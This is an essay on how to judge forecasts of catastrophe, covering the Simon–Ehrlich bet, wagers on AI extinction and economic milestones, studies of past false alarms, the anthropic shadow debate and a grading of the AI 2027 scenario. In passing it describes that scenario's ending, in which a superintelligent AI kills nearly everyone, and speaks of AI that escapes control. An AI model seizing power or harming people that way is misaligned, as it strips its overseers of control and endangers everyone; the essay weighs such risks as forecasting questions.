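Those 99 bets are weaker evidence than 99 independent bets would be, because each ten-year period shares nine years with the next. The data hold only ten decades that don't overlap. In an earlier study, which Kiel and colleagues cite, McClintick and Emmett found that Simon would have won five of the twentieth century's ten decades by large margins. A coin tossed ten times comes up heads six times or more in 38 per cent of trials, so a modest lead for either man could easily be chance.

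Pooley and Tupy reached the opposite result with prices up to 2019, mostly because they divided the price of the metals by the hourly pay of blue-collar workers, which gives how long a worker must work to buy them. Between 1900 and 2019, the dollar price of the metals and consumer prices both rose about thirtyfold, while hourly pay rose about 236-fold. After inflation, the metals cost roughly the same in 2019 as in 1900, but buying them took 87 per cent less working time.

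The original bet adjusted metal prices for consumer inflation, so the method of Kiel and colleagues is the right one for judging it, though working time is a good measure of how well people live. Pay rose about 19 per cent more than consumer prices in an average decade, so on Pooley and Tupy's working-time measure, the real price of metals can rise by that much before Ehrlich wins anything. Even with that advantage, Simon wins only 54.2 per cent of their 110 bets.

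Simon's share rises to 69.9 per cent when Pooley and Tupy leave out years when the United States was at war, in the spirit of the original clause. They count the War on Terror, which began in 2001, so the exclusion removes at least part of the metals boom of the 2000s. Kirchner attributes that boom to China's industrialisation, which had nothing to do with the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The Cato Institute's claim that Pooley and Tupy found Simon's win "robust to longer time periods" is therefore too strong.

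Price series that cover more years and more commodities make the contest look close to a draw. Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* reports that the data scientist Hannah Ritchie found that prices swung widely from decade to decade but were not much different in 2022 than in 1900. Kirchner used an index of 42 commodities, which was lower in 2024 than in 1980 but has trended modestly upward since 1950. If the bet had been made in 1900, Simon would have stayed ahead for 99 years, until China's growth pushed prices up.

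Flat prices damage Ehrlich's case more than Simon's. Between 1900 and 2019, world population grew nearly fivefold and mines produced far more metal, yet the real price of metal hardly moved. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that minerals were running out. But flat prices also give little support to Simon's bolder claim that shortages leave materials cheaper than they were before.

### The rematch that never happened

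Simon proposed another, larger bet, which Ehrlich declined. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered instead to bet on 15 predictions about the following decade. The predictions included more deaths from AIDS, less firewood and fertile cropland per person, smaller ocean catches and a wider gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity, but not mass starvation.

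Simon turned down Ehrlich and Schneider's offer. He compared it to betting on the weather and the state of the track at the next Olympics, when he was willing to bet that the athletes would perform better. He preferred direct measures of welfare such as life expectancy, food prices and calories. He also thought some measures could worsen for ten years without proving him wrong, because bad government policy could make environmental problems worse and pollution often rises while a country is getting richer, then falls later.

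Pierre Desrochers, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak worked out in 2021 who would have won, and the economist Bryan Caplan summarises their papers in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*. Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 of the 15 bets in 2004 and Simon one, with three too unclear to call. With the latest data, they would have won nine and Simon three. On the measures Simon preferred, he would have won nearly everything and lost only on skin cancer. Life expectancy, for example, rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018, and fish consumption per person also rose if farmed fish are included.

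Desrochers and colleagues conclude that the results "largely validated" Simon's optimism. That is fair with respect to human welfare, which some of the 15 measures barely reflect. Cropland per person falls whenever population grows faster than farmers clear land, and people burn less firewood as they get richer. But AIDS deaths are a direct measure of welfare, and Simon himself had listed mortality as one. Caplan concludes instead that the prospect of losing money led Ehrlich, who had predicted the end of England, to make 15 mild and mostly correct claims.

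### How to bet on extinction

The same test would be useful for AI, but an ordinary bet pays the winner after the event, so a pessimist who bet on human extinction could never collect. Caplan's solution is for the optimist to pay first. The pessimist can spend the money right away, and repays a larger sum if humanity still exists on an agreed date.

Such a bet works like a loan that the borrower may never have to repay. Suppose the optimist pays *X* now, and the pessimist promises to repay *Y*, adjusted for inflation, after *t* years. If savings earn a real return of *r* a year, *X* would grow to *X*(1 + *r*)ᵗ by then. A pessimist who puts the chance of extinction at *p* expects to repay (1 − *p*)*Y* on average. The pessimist breaks even when these amounts are equal, which gives *p* = 1 − *X*(1 + *r*)ᵗ/*Y*. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction above this value should want to borrow, and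 anyone who puts it below should want to lend.

Caplan (2017) made the best-known bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, or if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI that follows instructions. Yudkowsky was partly joking, and asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect record of winning bets.

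*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a larger bet. Vasco Grilo had given most of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had grown sceptical of it. He transferred €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn owes Grilo €20,000 plus inflation, payable in January 2028. Grilo assumed that he could otherwise have earned 5 per cent a year on shares, which would have turned €10,000 into about €12,000 over 3.67 years. He therefore needed at least a 60 per cent chance of getting his €20,000. On the same assumption, the bet is worthwhile for Colbourn if he puts the chance of extinction above 40 per cent. Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) describes a bet made that year, in which Colbourn took $250 from Caplan and owes him $500 in real terms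 if the world survives to 2030.

All three bets double the money, but the chance of extinction at which they break even varies widely with the length of the loan and the return on savings.

| Bet | Length | Real interest the pessimist pays | Break-even chance of extinction if savings earn 2% | If savings earn 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky | 13 years | 5.5% a year | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo–Colbourn | 3.67 years | 21% a year | 46% | 40% |
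| Caplan–Colbourn | just under 4 years | at least 19% a year | about 46% | about 39% |

We can therefore infer very little from Yudkowsky's acceptance about how likely he thought extinction was. Caplan writes in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he regards the bet mainly as one on real interest rates staying below 5.5 per cent.

Colbourn's terms are more demanding, but they don't show exactly what he believed either. Commenters objected that he could have borrowed the money more cheaply from a bank, which, like Grilo, couldn't collect after extinction. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him without a steady income, and that his main motive was to show how seriously he took the danger. He put the chance of not having to repay at about half, which is enough to justify the terms. He also thought money for PauseAI was worth more than twice as much in 2024 as in 2028.

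Grilo also has to trust Colbourn to pay, because a pessimist who spends the money may have nothing left in 2028. A pessimist could set aside the repayment as security, but would then have gained nothing to spend. This may be why Colbourn found few people willing to bet. He had publicly offered similar terms for almost a year, for up to $250,000, and had taken one bet of about $30.

A win for Grilo would not show that AI is safe either. He puts the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year, but someone who put it at 30 per cent by the end of 2027 should have taken his side of the bet too. One commenter who offered to bet against Colbourn described himself as concerned about AI. If humanity survives to 2028, the odds of Grilo's view relative to a 50 per cent forecast of extinction will double, because he thought survival twice as likely as that forecast implied. The odds will rise by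 only about a twentieth relative to a 5 per cent forecast.

Caplan argues that people who believed in AI doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. His argument holds only for someone nearly certain of doom. A person who sees a 20 per cent chance of extinction by 2030 also sees an 80 per cent chance of having to repay the debt.

### Betting on milestones instead

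People can avoid these difficulties by betting on something that leaves both sides alive to settle the bet. In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which challenged anyone who thought AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years to bet on a list of things it would be able to do. Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December. Their concessions were good evidence that AI was improving faster than they had expected, but the bet didn't test whether more capable systems would be dangerous.

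Astral Codex Ten quotes an offer the essayist Freddie deBoer made in February 2026 to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the economy within three years. DeBoer would win if 17 conditions all held on 14 February 2029. The conditions included American unemployment no higher than 18 per cent, output between 30 per cent below and 35 per cent above its February 2026 level, and no occupational category having lost half its jobs. Alexander did not accept these terms. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) reports that he expected AI to match human abilities in the early 2030s and to take a few more years to change the economy that much, and that he offered to make the same bet for 2036.

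The limits are so wide that deBoer could win in the middle of a depression. In a comment on the economist Arnold Kling's *AI and the Economy*, he explained that he had to make them wide because other disasters could breach narrower ones. Unemployment had reached about 15 per cent in 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. Yet he could also lose while nearly everyone's life went on as before. Manifold's play-money market, *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, gave him a 61 per cent chance, and Kling gave him about 60.

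One badly worded condition explains much of that doubt. Traders on a companion market at Manifold gave only a 71 per cent chance that no occupational category would lose half its jobs, so by their estimate the chance of all 17 conditions holding was at most 71 per cent. It is unclear whether a category means a broad group, such as health care support, or a single trade, such as translators. Under the second reading, deBoer could lose the bet if translators alone lost half their jobs.

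The philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll agreed on a much cleaner test that August. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American output per person is at least 15 per cent above the highest level reached a year or more earlier. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans, not AI systems.

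A bet of one dollar to win four breaks even if the chance of winning is 20 per cent. MacAskill's side may need to believe the chance is somewhat higher, because they would collect just after incomes had jumped, when an extra dollar mattered less. If they win, Moll and Ho will have been wrong about growth, but the boom could still be either safe or disastrous.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wins $5,000 from Caplan if the world economy changes dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044 (Caplan, *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*). He suspects AI will cause the change but hasn't decided which way it will go. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, defined by the revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip-maker Nvidia. Such a crash would not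 show whether a later AI system could be controlled.

Three imagined futures show what the main bets can distinguish.

| What happens | Caplan–Yudkowsky, to 2030 | deBoer's offer, to 2029 | Growth bet, to 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls | Caplan wins | deBoer wins | Moll and Ho win |
| AI transforms the economy by 2029 and nobody dies | Caplan wins | deBoer loses | MacAskill's side wins |
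| The economy looks ordinary until AI kills everyone in 2031 | Caplan wins | deBoer wins | Nobody collects |

The last row poses the same problem for stock markets. The economist Tyler Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI to name investments that would pay if they are right. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) replies that such people mostly gave him optimistic advice, such as buying Nvidia shares, and that it paid off well. But investors profit from those shares if AI becomes important, so the gains don't show that it will be deadly.

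Strange Loop Canon, a blog on technology and finance, suggests that pessimists could buy options that pay out if share prices fall. That might work if AI became visibly harder to control and other investors became alarmed while the options could still be paid out. But a pessimist who bet too early could run out of money before prices fell, even if the prediction was right. If the catastrophe comes without warning, the blog concludes, "there are no bets available to you".

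## Do past false alarms make the next warning less credible?

No bet can settle in advance whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so many doubters turn to the record of earlier warnings. In 2024 Scott Alexander wrote an essay about the crudest form of this argument after reading a long social media thread about people who had once feared coffee. Its point was that AI will turn out to be safe because coffee did.

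### One failed warning

Alexander has many times heard people argue that AI won't cause a catastrophe because an earlier feared disaster, usually overpopulation or global cooling, didn't happen. He parodies this as arguing that AI is a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut were fish. He then tries to work out what better argument people might have in mind.

They might mean that most new technologies turn out well, but overpopulation isn't a technology. Or they might mean that the world has never ended, so prophets of doom are always wrong. Alexander answers that warnings about overpopulation predicted mass death rather than human extinction, and that prophecies of mass death have come true, such as those about the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. These examples are weaker than he suggests, because he doesn't show that anyone predicted them. Many people did predict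 the Second World War, but hardly anyone predicted AIDS before doctors saw the first patients.

A failed warning proves that experts can be wrong. That refutes anyone who is completely certain of catastrophe, but few people are. It gives everyone else almost no reason to change their estimate of the risk, just as news of one lottery winner is no reason to expect to win.

The coffee story might also remind people of other scares that came to nothing, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. Alexander takes this version of the argument more seriously, but in response he lists dangers that people took too lightly, including tobacco, leaded petrol, the painkiller OxyContin and al-Qaeda. The reminder is useful only if false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubts that anyone has shown this.

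Alexander admits that his own side argues in the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms in 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. Alexander used to find this story a helpful warning against being too sure that superhuman AI was impossible. But one wrong denial doesn't show that such an AI is possible, just as one wrong warning doesn't show that it is safe.

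How much an example should count also depends on how somebody found it. Alexander imagines someone who sets out to argue that Russia will beat Ukraine and cites Russia's good tanks. If a hundred things matter in a war about as much as tanks, that person was bound to find some that favour Russia, so the tanks are very weak evidence. They would be slightly stronger evidence if somebody had come across them by chance. Similarly, Ehrlich's failure is almost no evidence of how common failed prophets are, because anyone looking for one will find him whether they are common or rare.

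### What a fair sample would show

Sceptics can repair the argument from past false alarms by choosing a sample of possible disasters without regard to how they turned out, then checking how often disaster followed a warning.

| | Disaster | No disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody warned | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| Nobody warned | 1 | 45 | 46 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Disaster followed 9 of the 54 warnings, or 16.7 per cent. It struck in only 10 per cent of all the cases, and in about 2 per cent of those without a warning. Someone who hears a warning should therefore raise their estimate of the risk from 10 per cent to 16.7 per cent, even though five in six warnings were false.

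The size of the increase depends on how much more often people warn before disasters than before harmless events. In the example, they warned before 90 per cent of the disasters and 50 per cent of the harmless events, so a warning multiplies the odds of disaster by 90/50, or 1.8. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1.8 to 9, which is the same as 1 to 5, or a probability of 16.7 per cent.

If people had also warned before 90 per cent of the safe cases, the multiplier would be 1 and a warning would carry no information. If Landau-Taylor is right about the public appetite for doom, the real multiplier may be close to that. Even then, the risk would stay at 10 per cent, because a worthless warning is a reason to ignore the person who gave it, not to lower the estimate of the danger.

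Counting Ehrlich as another false alarm in the sample lowers the figure from 9 in 54 (16.7 per cent) to 9 in 55 (16.4 per cent). It would take 36 such failures, including his, to lower it to 10 per cent.

A single false alarm matters more to somebody who knows of few other warnings. A rule of thumb that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of disaster as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* disasters in *n* warnings. With no cases, the estimate is 50 per cent, and one false alarm cuts it to 33 per cent. After 54 cases, 9 of them disasters, one more false alarm only lowers it from 17.9 per cent to 17.5. Most adults can already remember several false alarms, so they are much closer to the person who knows of 54 cases than to the person who knows of none.

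A count of false alarms must also exclude disasters that people prevented. Suppose that in 5 of the 45 safe cases with a warning, disaster would have come if nobody had acted. The danger was then real in 14 of the 54 cases, or 26 per cent, although disaster struck in only 9, or 17 per cent. The lower figure shows how often disaster follows a warning when people usually do something about it, but the higher one is more useful to somebody deciding whether to act.

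Alexander's list of neglected dangers needs sorting in a similar way. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, soon after it went on sale, and most countries kept using it for another half-century or more. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* has a chapter on it. Leaded petrol belongs in the top left box of the table and supports listening to warnings. A disaster that nobody foresaw belongs in the box below. It makes an absence of warnings less reassuring, but it doesn't make the people who give warnings more credible.

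### Three attempts at a count

Alexander wrote that nobody had shown which kind of mistake is more common, and that perhaps nobody could. At least three groups of researchers have tried something similar for modern health and environmental scares.

The most thorough count is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which appeared in the European Environment Agency's 2013 report. While preparing its first volume on ignored warnings, published in 2001, the agency had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner looked for examples by searching for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

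They then counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk from an activity and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they took to mean 67 per cent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. To judge the evidence, they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and then for journal articles.

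| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, damage to the ozone layer, radon gas in houses |
| Unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified crops |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer, the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the possible harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
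| False alarm that led to regulation | 4 | Saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu in 1976, southern corn leaf blight |

The United States required a warning label on saccharin because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, through a process that scientists later judged irrelevant to people. American regulators were also slow to approve irradiated food, which later reviews found safe to eat. None of the 88 cases is about famine, and only one of the four, corn leaf blight, involved a threat to the harvest. The fungus had ruined much of the American corn crop in 1970, so the Department of Agriculture arranged for farmers to plant more corn in 1971. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

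Only four of the 88 alarms were false, but that does not mean that only 5 per cent of all warnings are. Hansen and Tickner started from alarms that critics of regulation had already called false, and most came from just four authors or pairs of authors. Their count is therefore better evidence about the critics' accuracy than about that of the people who raised the alarms. The critics were often wrong, since nearly a third of their supposed false alarms were real risks.

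The definition also lowers the count by excluding the alarms over coffee and the MMR vaccine, which were false in the ordinary sense but did not lead governments to act. Adding all 11 unregulated cases would overcount, since one of them is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women. The 32 unsettled cases matter even more. Hansen and Tickner called an alarm false only if there was good evidence of harmlessness, which is hard to get. The international agency that classifies causes of cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. Mobile phones were among the unsettled cases in 2013, but in 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between them and brain cancer.

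Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently. They still conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution, because false alarms are rare compared with ignored dangers. Their evidence doesn't establish this comparison, because they searched for false alarms under a strict definition and did not count ignored dangers in the same way.

The sociologist Allan Mazur had a better sample. He took 31 public controversies over the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971 from an earlier book by Edward Lawless, and judged them with 30 more years of evidence. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's 2004 book in *Resources*, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Lawless chose his cases from more than 200 without strict criteria, so they are not a random sample. Even if they were, the result would be consistent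 with anywhere from about 40 to 75 per cent of such warnings being valid, because there are only 31 cases.

Mazur also looked for signs that separated true warnings from false ones. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared on their own were also right more often than those that appeared when the news was already full of other threats. Heavy publicity made no difference, which counts against treating a warning's popularity as a sign that it is false. None of these signs is reliable. Rachel Carson correctly warned the public about the harm done by DDT, although she wrote as a journalist and at a time when people still remembered other health scares.

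A third count entirely favours the sceptics. In *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011) told a committee of the US Congress that they had found 26 past alarms similar to the one about global warming, and that none of the forecasts behind them had proved correct. To find these cases, they asked experts for examples of costly alarms, then kept those in which scientists, politicians and journalists had predicted catastrophe from human effects on the environment. They recommended that the government stop paying for climate research.

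The statistician Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the general method and checked the two cases he knew about. For power lines and cancer, he thought the right verdict was no effect, but the list scored the forecast as wrong in direction, as if power lines prevented cancer. It gave the same score to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Gelman had worked on radon for years and believed it caused several thousand cancers a year in the United States. Hansen and Tickner also class it as a real risk. Such an error matters a great deal because the headline result is that nobody was ever right. The forecast the list was meant to support has also done badly, because by 2024 the world was more than half a degree Celsius warmer than in 2011.

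These counts put the share of valid warnings at 58 per cent, at least 32 per cent, and zero. Mazur's is the most useful because his cases came from someone who was not collecting either successes or failures. It does not support the idea that warnings about new technology are nearly always wrong. It is also little help in judging warnings that everyone will die, because it includes none.

### Warnings that were half right

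The results also depend on what counts as being right. In October 2025 the blogger algon33 published "The Doomers Were Right", which revisits examples people use to mock fear of change. Critics of television said it would damage people's ability to read difficult books, opponents of textile machines said they would put weavers out of work, kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Socrates thought that writing would weaken memory. algon33 argues that all of this happened. algon33 still thinks the changes were worth it on balance, but the people who gave the warnings might not have agreed.

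One reader objected that picking out successful warnings is no better than picking out failures, and listed failures including a prediction that the Rapture would come in September 2025 and the claim that *Dungeons & Dragons* would lead children to Satanism. Finding out whether people exaggerate new dangers requires collecting cases without knowing how they will turn out. Another reader noticed that nearly all of the essay's examples are about moral or cultural decline, which is different from predicting that everyone on Earth will die.

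Both objections are right. The essay's scoring is also too generous, because it gives full credit for foreseeing a change even when the forecaster was wrong about how much harm it would do. That standard would count Ehrlich as right because he was accurate about population growth in the 1970s, even though he was wrong about the deaths, which were the point of his warning. The essay is more useful as a caution to sceptics, who often judge a warning by its most extreme version and forget that the milder one came true.

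### Which past cases resemble AI?

Statisticians call the set of past cases used for comparison a reference class. Adding Ehrlich to the invented sample moved the estimate by a third of a percentage point, but replacing Armstrong's list with Mazur's moves it by 58 points. Most of the disagreement about what history implies for AI therefore comes from the choice of reference class, and there are at least three obvious candidates.

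The failures of people who got their dates for doomsday from scripture or dreams are poor evidence about warnings that rest on something else. The broadest comparison, with every past prophecy of doom, includes those failures and makes the AI warning look very unlikely to be right.

Forecasts that a resource will run out are more alike. Malthus, Jevons, Ehrlich and *The Limits to Growth* all underestimated how far people would find substitutes or produce more, so a new forecast of the same kind deserves suspicion. Some warnings of this kind have still been right. Newfoundland's cod fishery collapsed in 1992, after inshore fishermen had complained for years that the fish were disappearing. Warnings about AI belong in this group only if the danger resembles a shortage, which few people on either side of the argument believe.

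The remaining comparison is with warnings from people who helped to build the technology. In June 1945 a group of scientists working on the atomic bomb, led by James Franck, told the American government that using it without warning would start an arms race, and one followed. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned the same year that careless use would make bacteria resistant to it, which it did. K. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, wrote in 1986 that self-copying machines might consume the living world, but later decided that the fear was overdone. Biologists paused some genetic engineering in 1974 because it might create dangerous organisms. No engineered organism has caused a disaster so far, though nobody can be sure how much the precautions contributed. This comparison seems to support the AI warning much more than the others do, but four well-known examples are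 not a fair sample.

A warning is also more credible when other experts share the fear. In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, sued in Hawaii to stop it, arguing that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists who had studied the question overwhelmingly agreed that the machine was safe. Leading AI researchers, however, disagree about the danger from AI.

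The swine flu epidemic predicted in 1976 never came, and the false alarm shows how a small reference class can mislead careful people. In January that year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the flu of 1918, and one of them died. Scientists reasoned that a major epidemic had followed every previous new strain. They also noticed that epidemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, eleven years apart, so another seemed due. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, and a study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild.

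The experiment infected only six volunteers, but it used the virus in question, whereas the past epidemics involved other strains. A reference class is most valuable when people know little else about a case, and it should count for less as direct evidence accumulates. In 1968 a reader who knew nothing about farming could reasonably have doubted Ehrlich because Malthus had been wrong, but someone who had seen the new wheat growing in Punjab had a much better reason to doubt him.

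### Nobody can look back on an extinction

No prediction of human extinction has come true, but we could not have observed any other record, because if one had come true, nobody would be alive to examine it. This problem is usually called an observer selection effect.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could wipe out all observers, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, because observers can only look back on a history they survived. Suppose that a supervolcano has a chance *p* of erupting in each period, and that life has a chance *q* of surviving each eruption. Among the periods that life survives, the share with an eruption is *pq*/(1 − *p* + *pq*). If *p* is one half and *q* is one tenth, that share is 1 in 11, so survivors who relied on the geological record would underestimate the frequency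 of eruptions by a factor of 5.5. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that past frequencies deserve no confidence for events that are certain to kill everyone.

The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. A long history without a fatal eruption is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and he shows that this exactly cancels the bias. The chance of seeing *k* eruptions in *n* periods, none of them fatal, is

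C(*n*, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ · *q*ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to arrange the eruptions. The factor *q*ᵏ is the same whatever *p* is, so it drops out when survivors compare one possible value of *p* with another. What remains is the formula for *k* heads in *n* tosses of a coin, and the best estimate of *p* is simply *k*/*n*. If survivors find one eruption in 11 periods, that record is about 70 times more likely if the true rate is 1 in 11 than if it is one half.

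The dispute is partly about which of two analogies fits humanity's survival. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. Their age is no evidence that the diet works, because the researcher would have found such people whether or not it does. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence for the diet. Believers in the anthropic shadow think humanity is like the first group, while Thomas thinks its survival is informative in the way the second group's is.

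To show why, he imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill can treat Earth's long survival as a sign that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows all the same facts about its history. The only difference is that each knows which of the two they are, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change what Jack can infer about eruptions.

Other philosophers are most likely to reject an earlier step, where Thomas lets Jill reason about eruptions as she would about coins. Eruptions affect how many people ever live, and some theories say that this matters. Imagine somebody who knows the chances of an eruption but not who they are. In a world of 10 people they have a 1 in 10 chance of being Jill, and in a world of 100 a 1 in 100 chance, so finding out that they are Jill favours the smaller world by ten to one. If their beliefs matched the known chances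 before they found out, those beliefs would no longer match afterwards. Thomas replies that people should match their beliefs to the chances in normal situations, when they know who they are, and not worry about what somebody with total amnesia ought to think. That is reasonable, since otherwise the right way to bet on a coin could depend on how many people will be born as a result of the toss. *against anthropic shadow*, a post on an online forum, also rejects the selection effect, though it labels its conclusion extremely uncertain.

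If Thomas is right, sceptics can cite humanity's survival as evidence, but its strength depends on how long people have faced the danger. He discusses a 2019 estimate based on the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the annual risk of extinction is 1 in 100 million than if it is 1 in 14,000. This is excellent evidence that the risk from asteroids and volcanoes is low. Survival is much weaker evidence about a danger that began 80 years ago, because humanity would have a 45 per cent chance of lasting that long even if the risk were 1 per cent a year. It is weaker still for AI, since the main warnings are about systems more capable than any that exist.

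Observer selection, the fact that nobody could survive to record a human extinction, does not excuse the failed famine forecasts. Two hundred million deaths in the 1970s would have killed about 5 per cent of the world's population, and the survivors would have recorded the famine, as they did the Chinese famine of 1959–61. People would also have recorded an AI disaster that killed millions, or a loss of control that left people alive. The absence of any such event from the record is therefore ordinary evidence about the AI systems that people have used so far.

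## How do the forecasts of AI's warners and doubters compare with Ehrlich's?

Ehrlich was about right on population growth, which he thought would cause the famines, and badly wrong on how many people would starve. Forecasts about AI also cover both what AI systems will be able to do and the harm they will cause. Warners and doubters have both made predictions about capability that anyone can now check. Most of their predictions about catastrophe cannot be checked yet, but one that a well-known warner made in the 1990s has already failed.

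### Yudkowsky's early predictions

In 1999, when he was about 20, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, to arrive no later than 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default. Two years later he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel (2022) collects these and other failures in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*. He calls the record fairly mixed at best and warns people against deferring too much to Yudkowsky, who now thinks misaligned AI is virtually certain to kill everyone.

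The nanotechnology prediction is the closest thing in the AI debate to Ehrlich's famine predictions, since it included a deadline and a death toll and did not come true. Yudkowsky has not defended it, and on his website he tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. That is a better response than Ehrlich's, but people can still reasonably take the mistake into account when judging Yudkowsky's confidence today.

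Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's failed forecasts should not count for much, because he went looking for failures and a fair score would need the successes too. After a long discussion, Garfinkel added that he would now either drop his overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* offers a much fuller test. The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published this scenario in April 2025, with Scott Alexander among the authors. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. The group included many numbers so that people could check them.

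Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the predictions themselves in February 2026 (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, and overall they got about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They averaged within categories first, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75 per cent. By August, with more data, their estimate was 70 to 90 per cent (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

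| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

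The software score had started at 72 per cent, so models gained only 2.5 of the 13 points forecast. Forecasters surveyed about 2025 also overestimated progress on the same test, expecting 88 per cent by the end of the year when the real figure was 81, but they underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later. The people who expected it sooner were therefore probably further off on benchmarks that year.

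The length of task that an AI can handle measures progress better than most test scores do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that it is now doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

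That growth is very fast, but slower than in *AI 2027*. At the scenario's speed, models would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Getting from 27 hours to 120 takes a little over two doublings, so public models are about eight months behind even at the easier 50 per cent standard. The comparison is rough, because METR has changed its tasks and the companies have stronger unreleased models.

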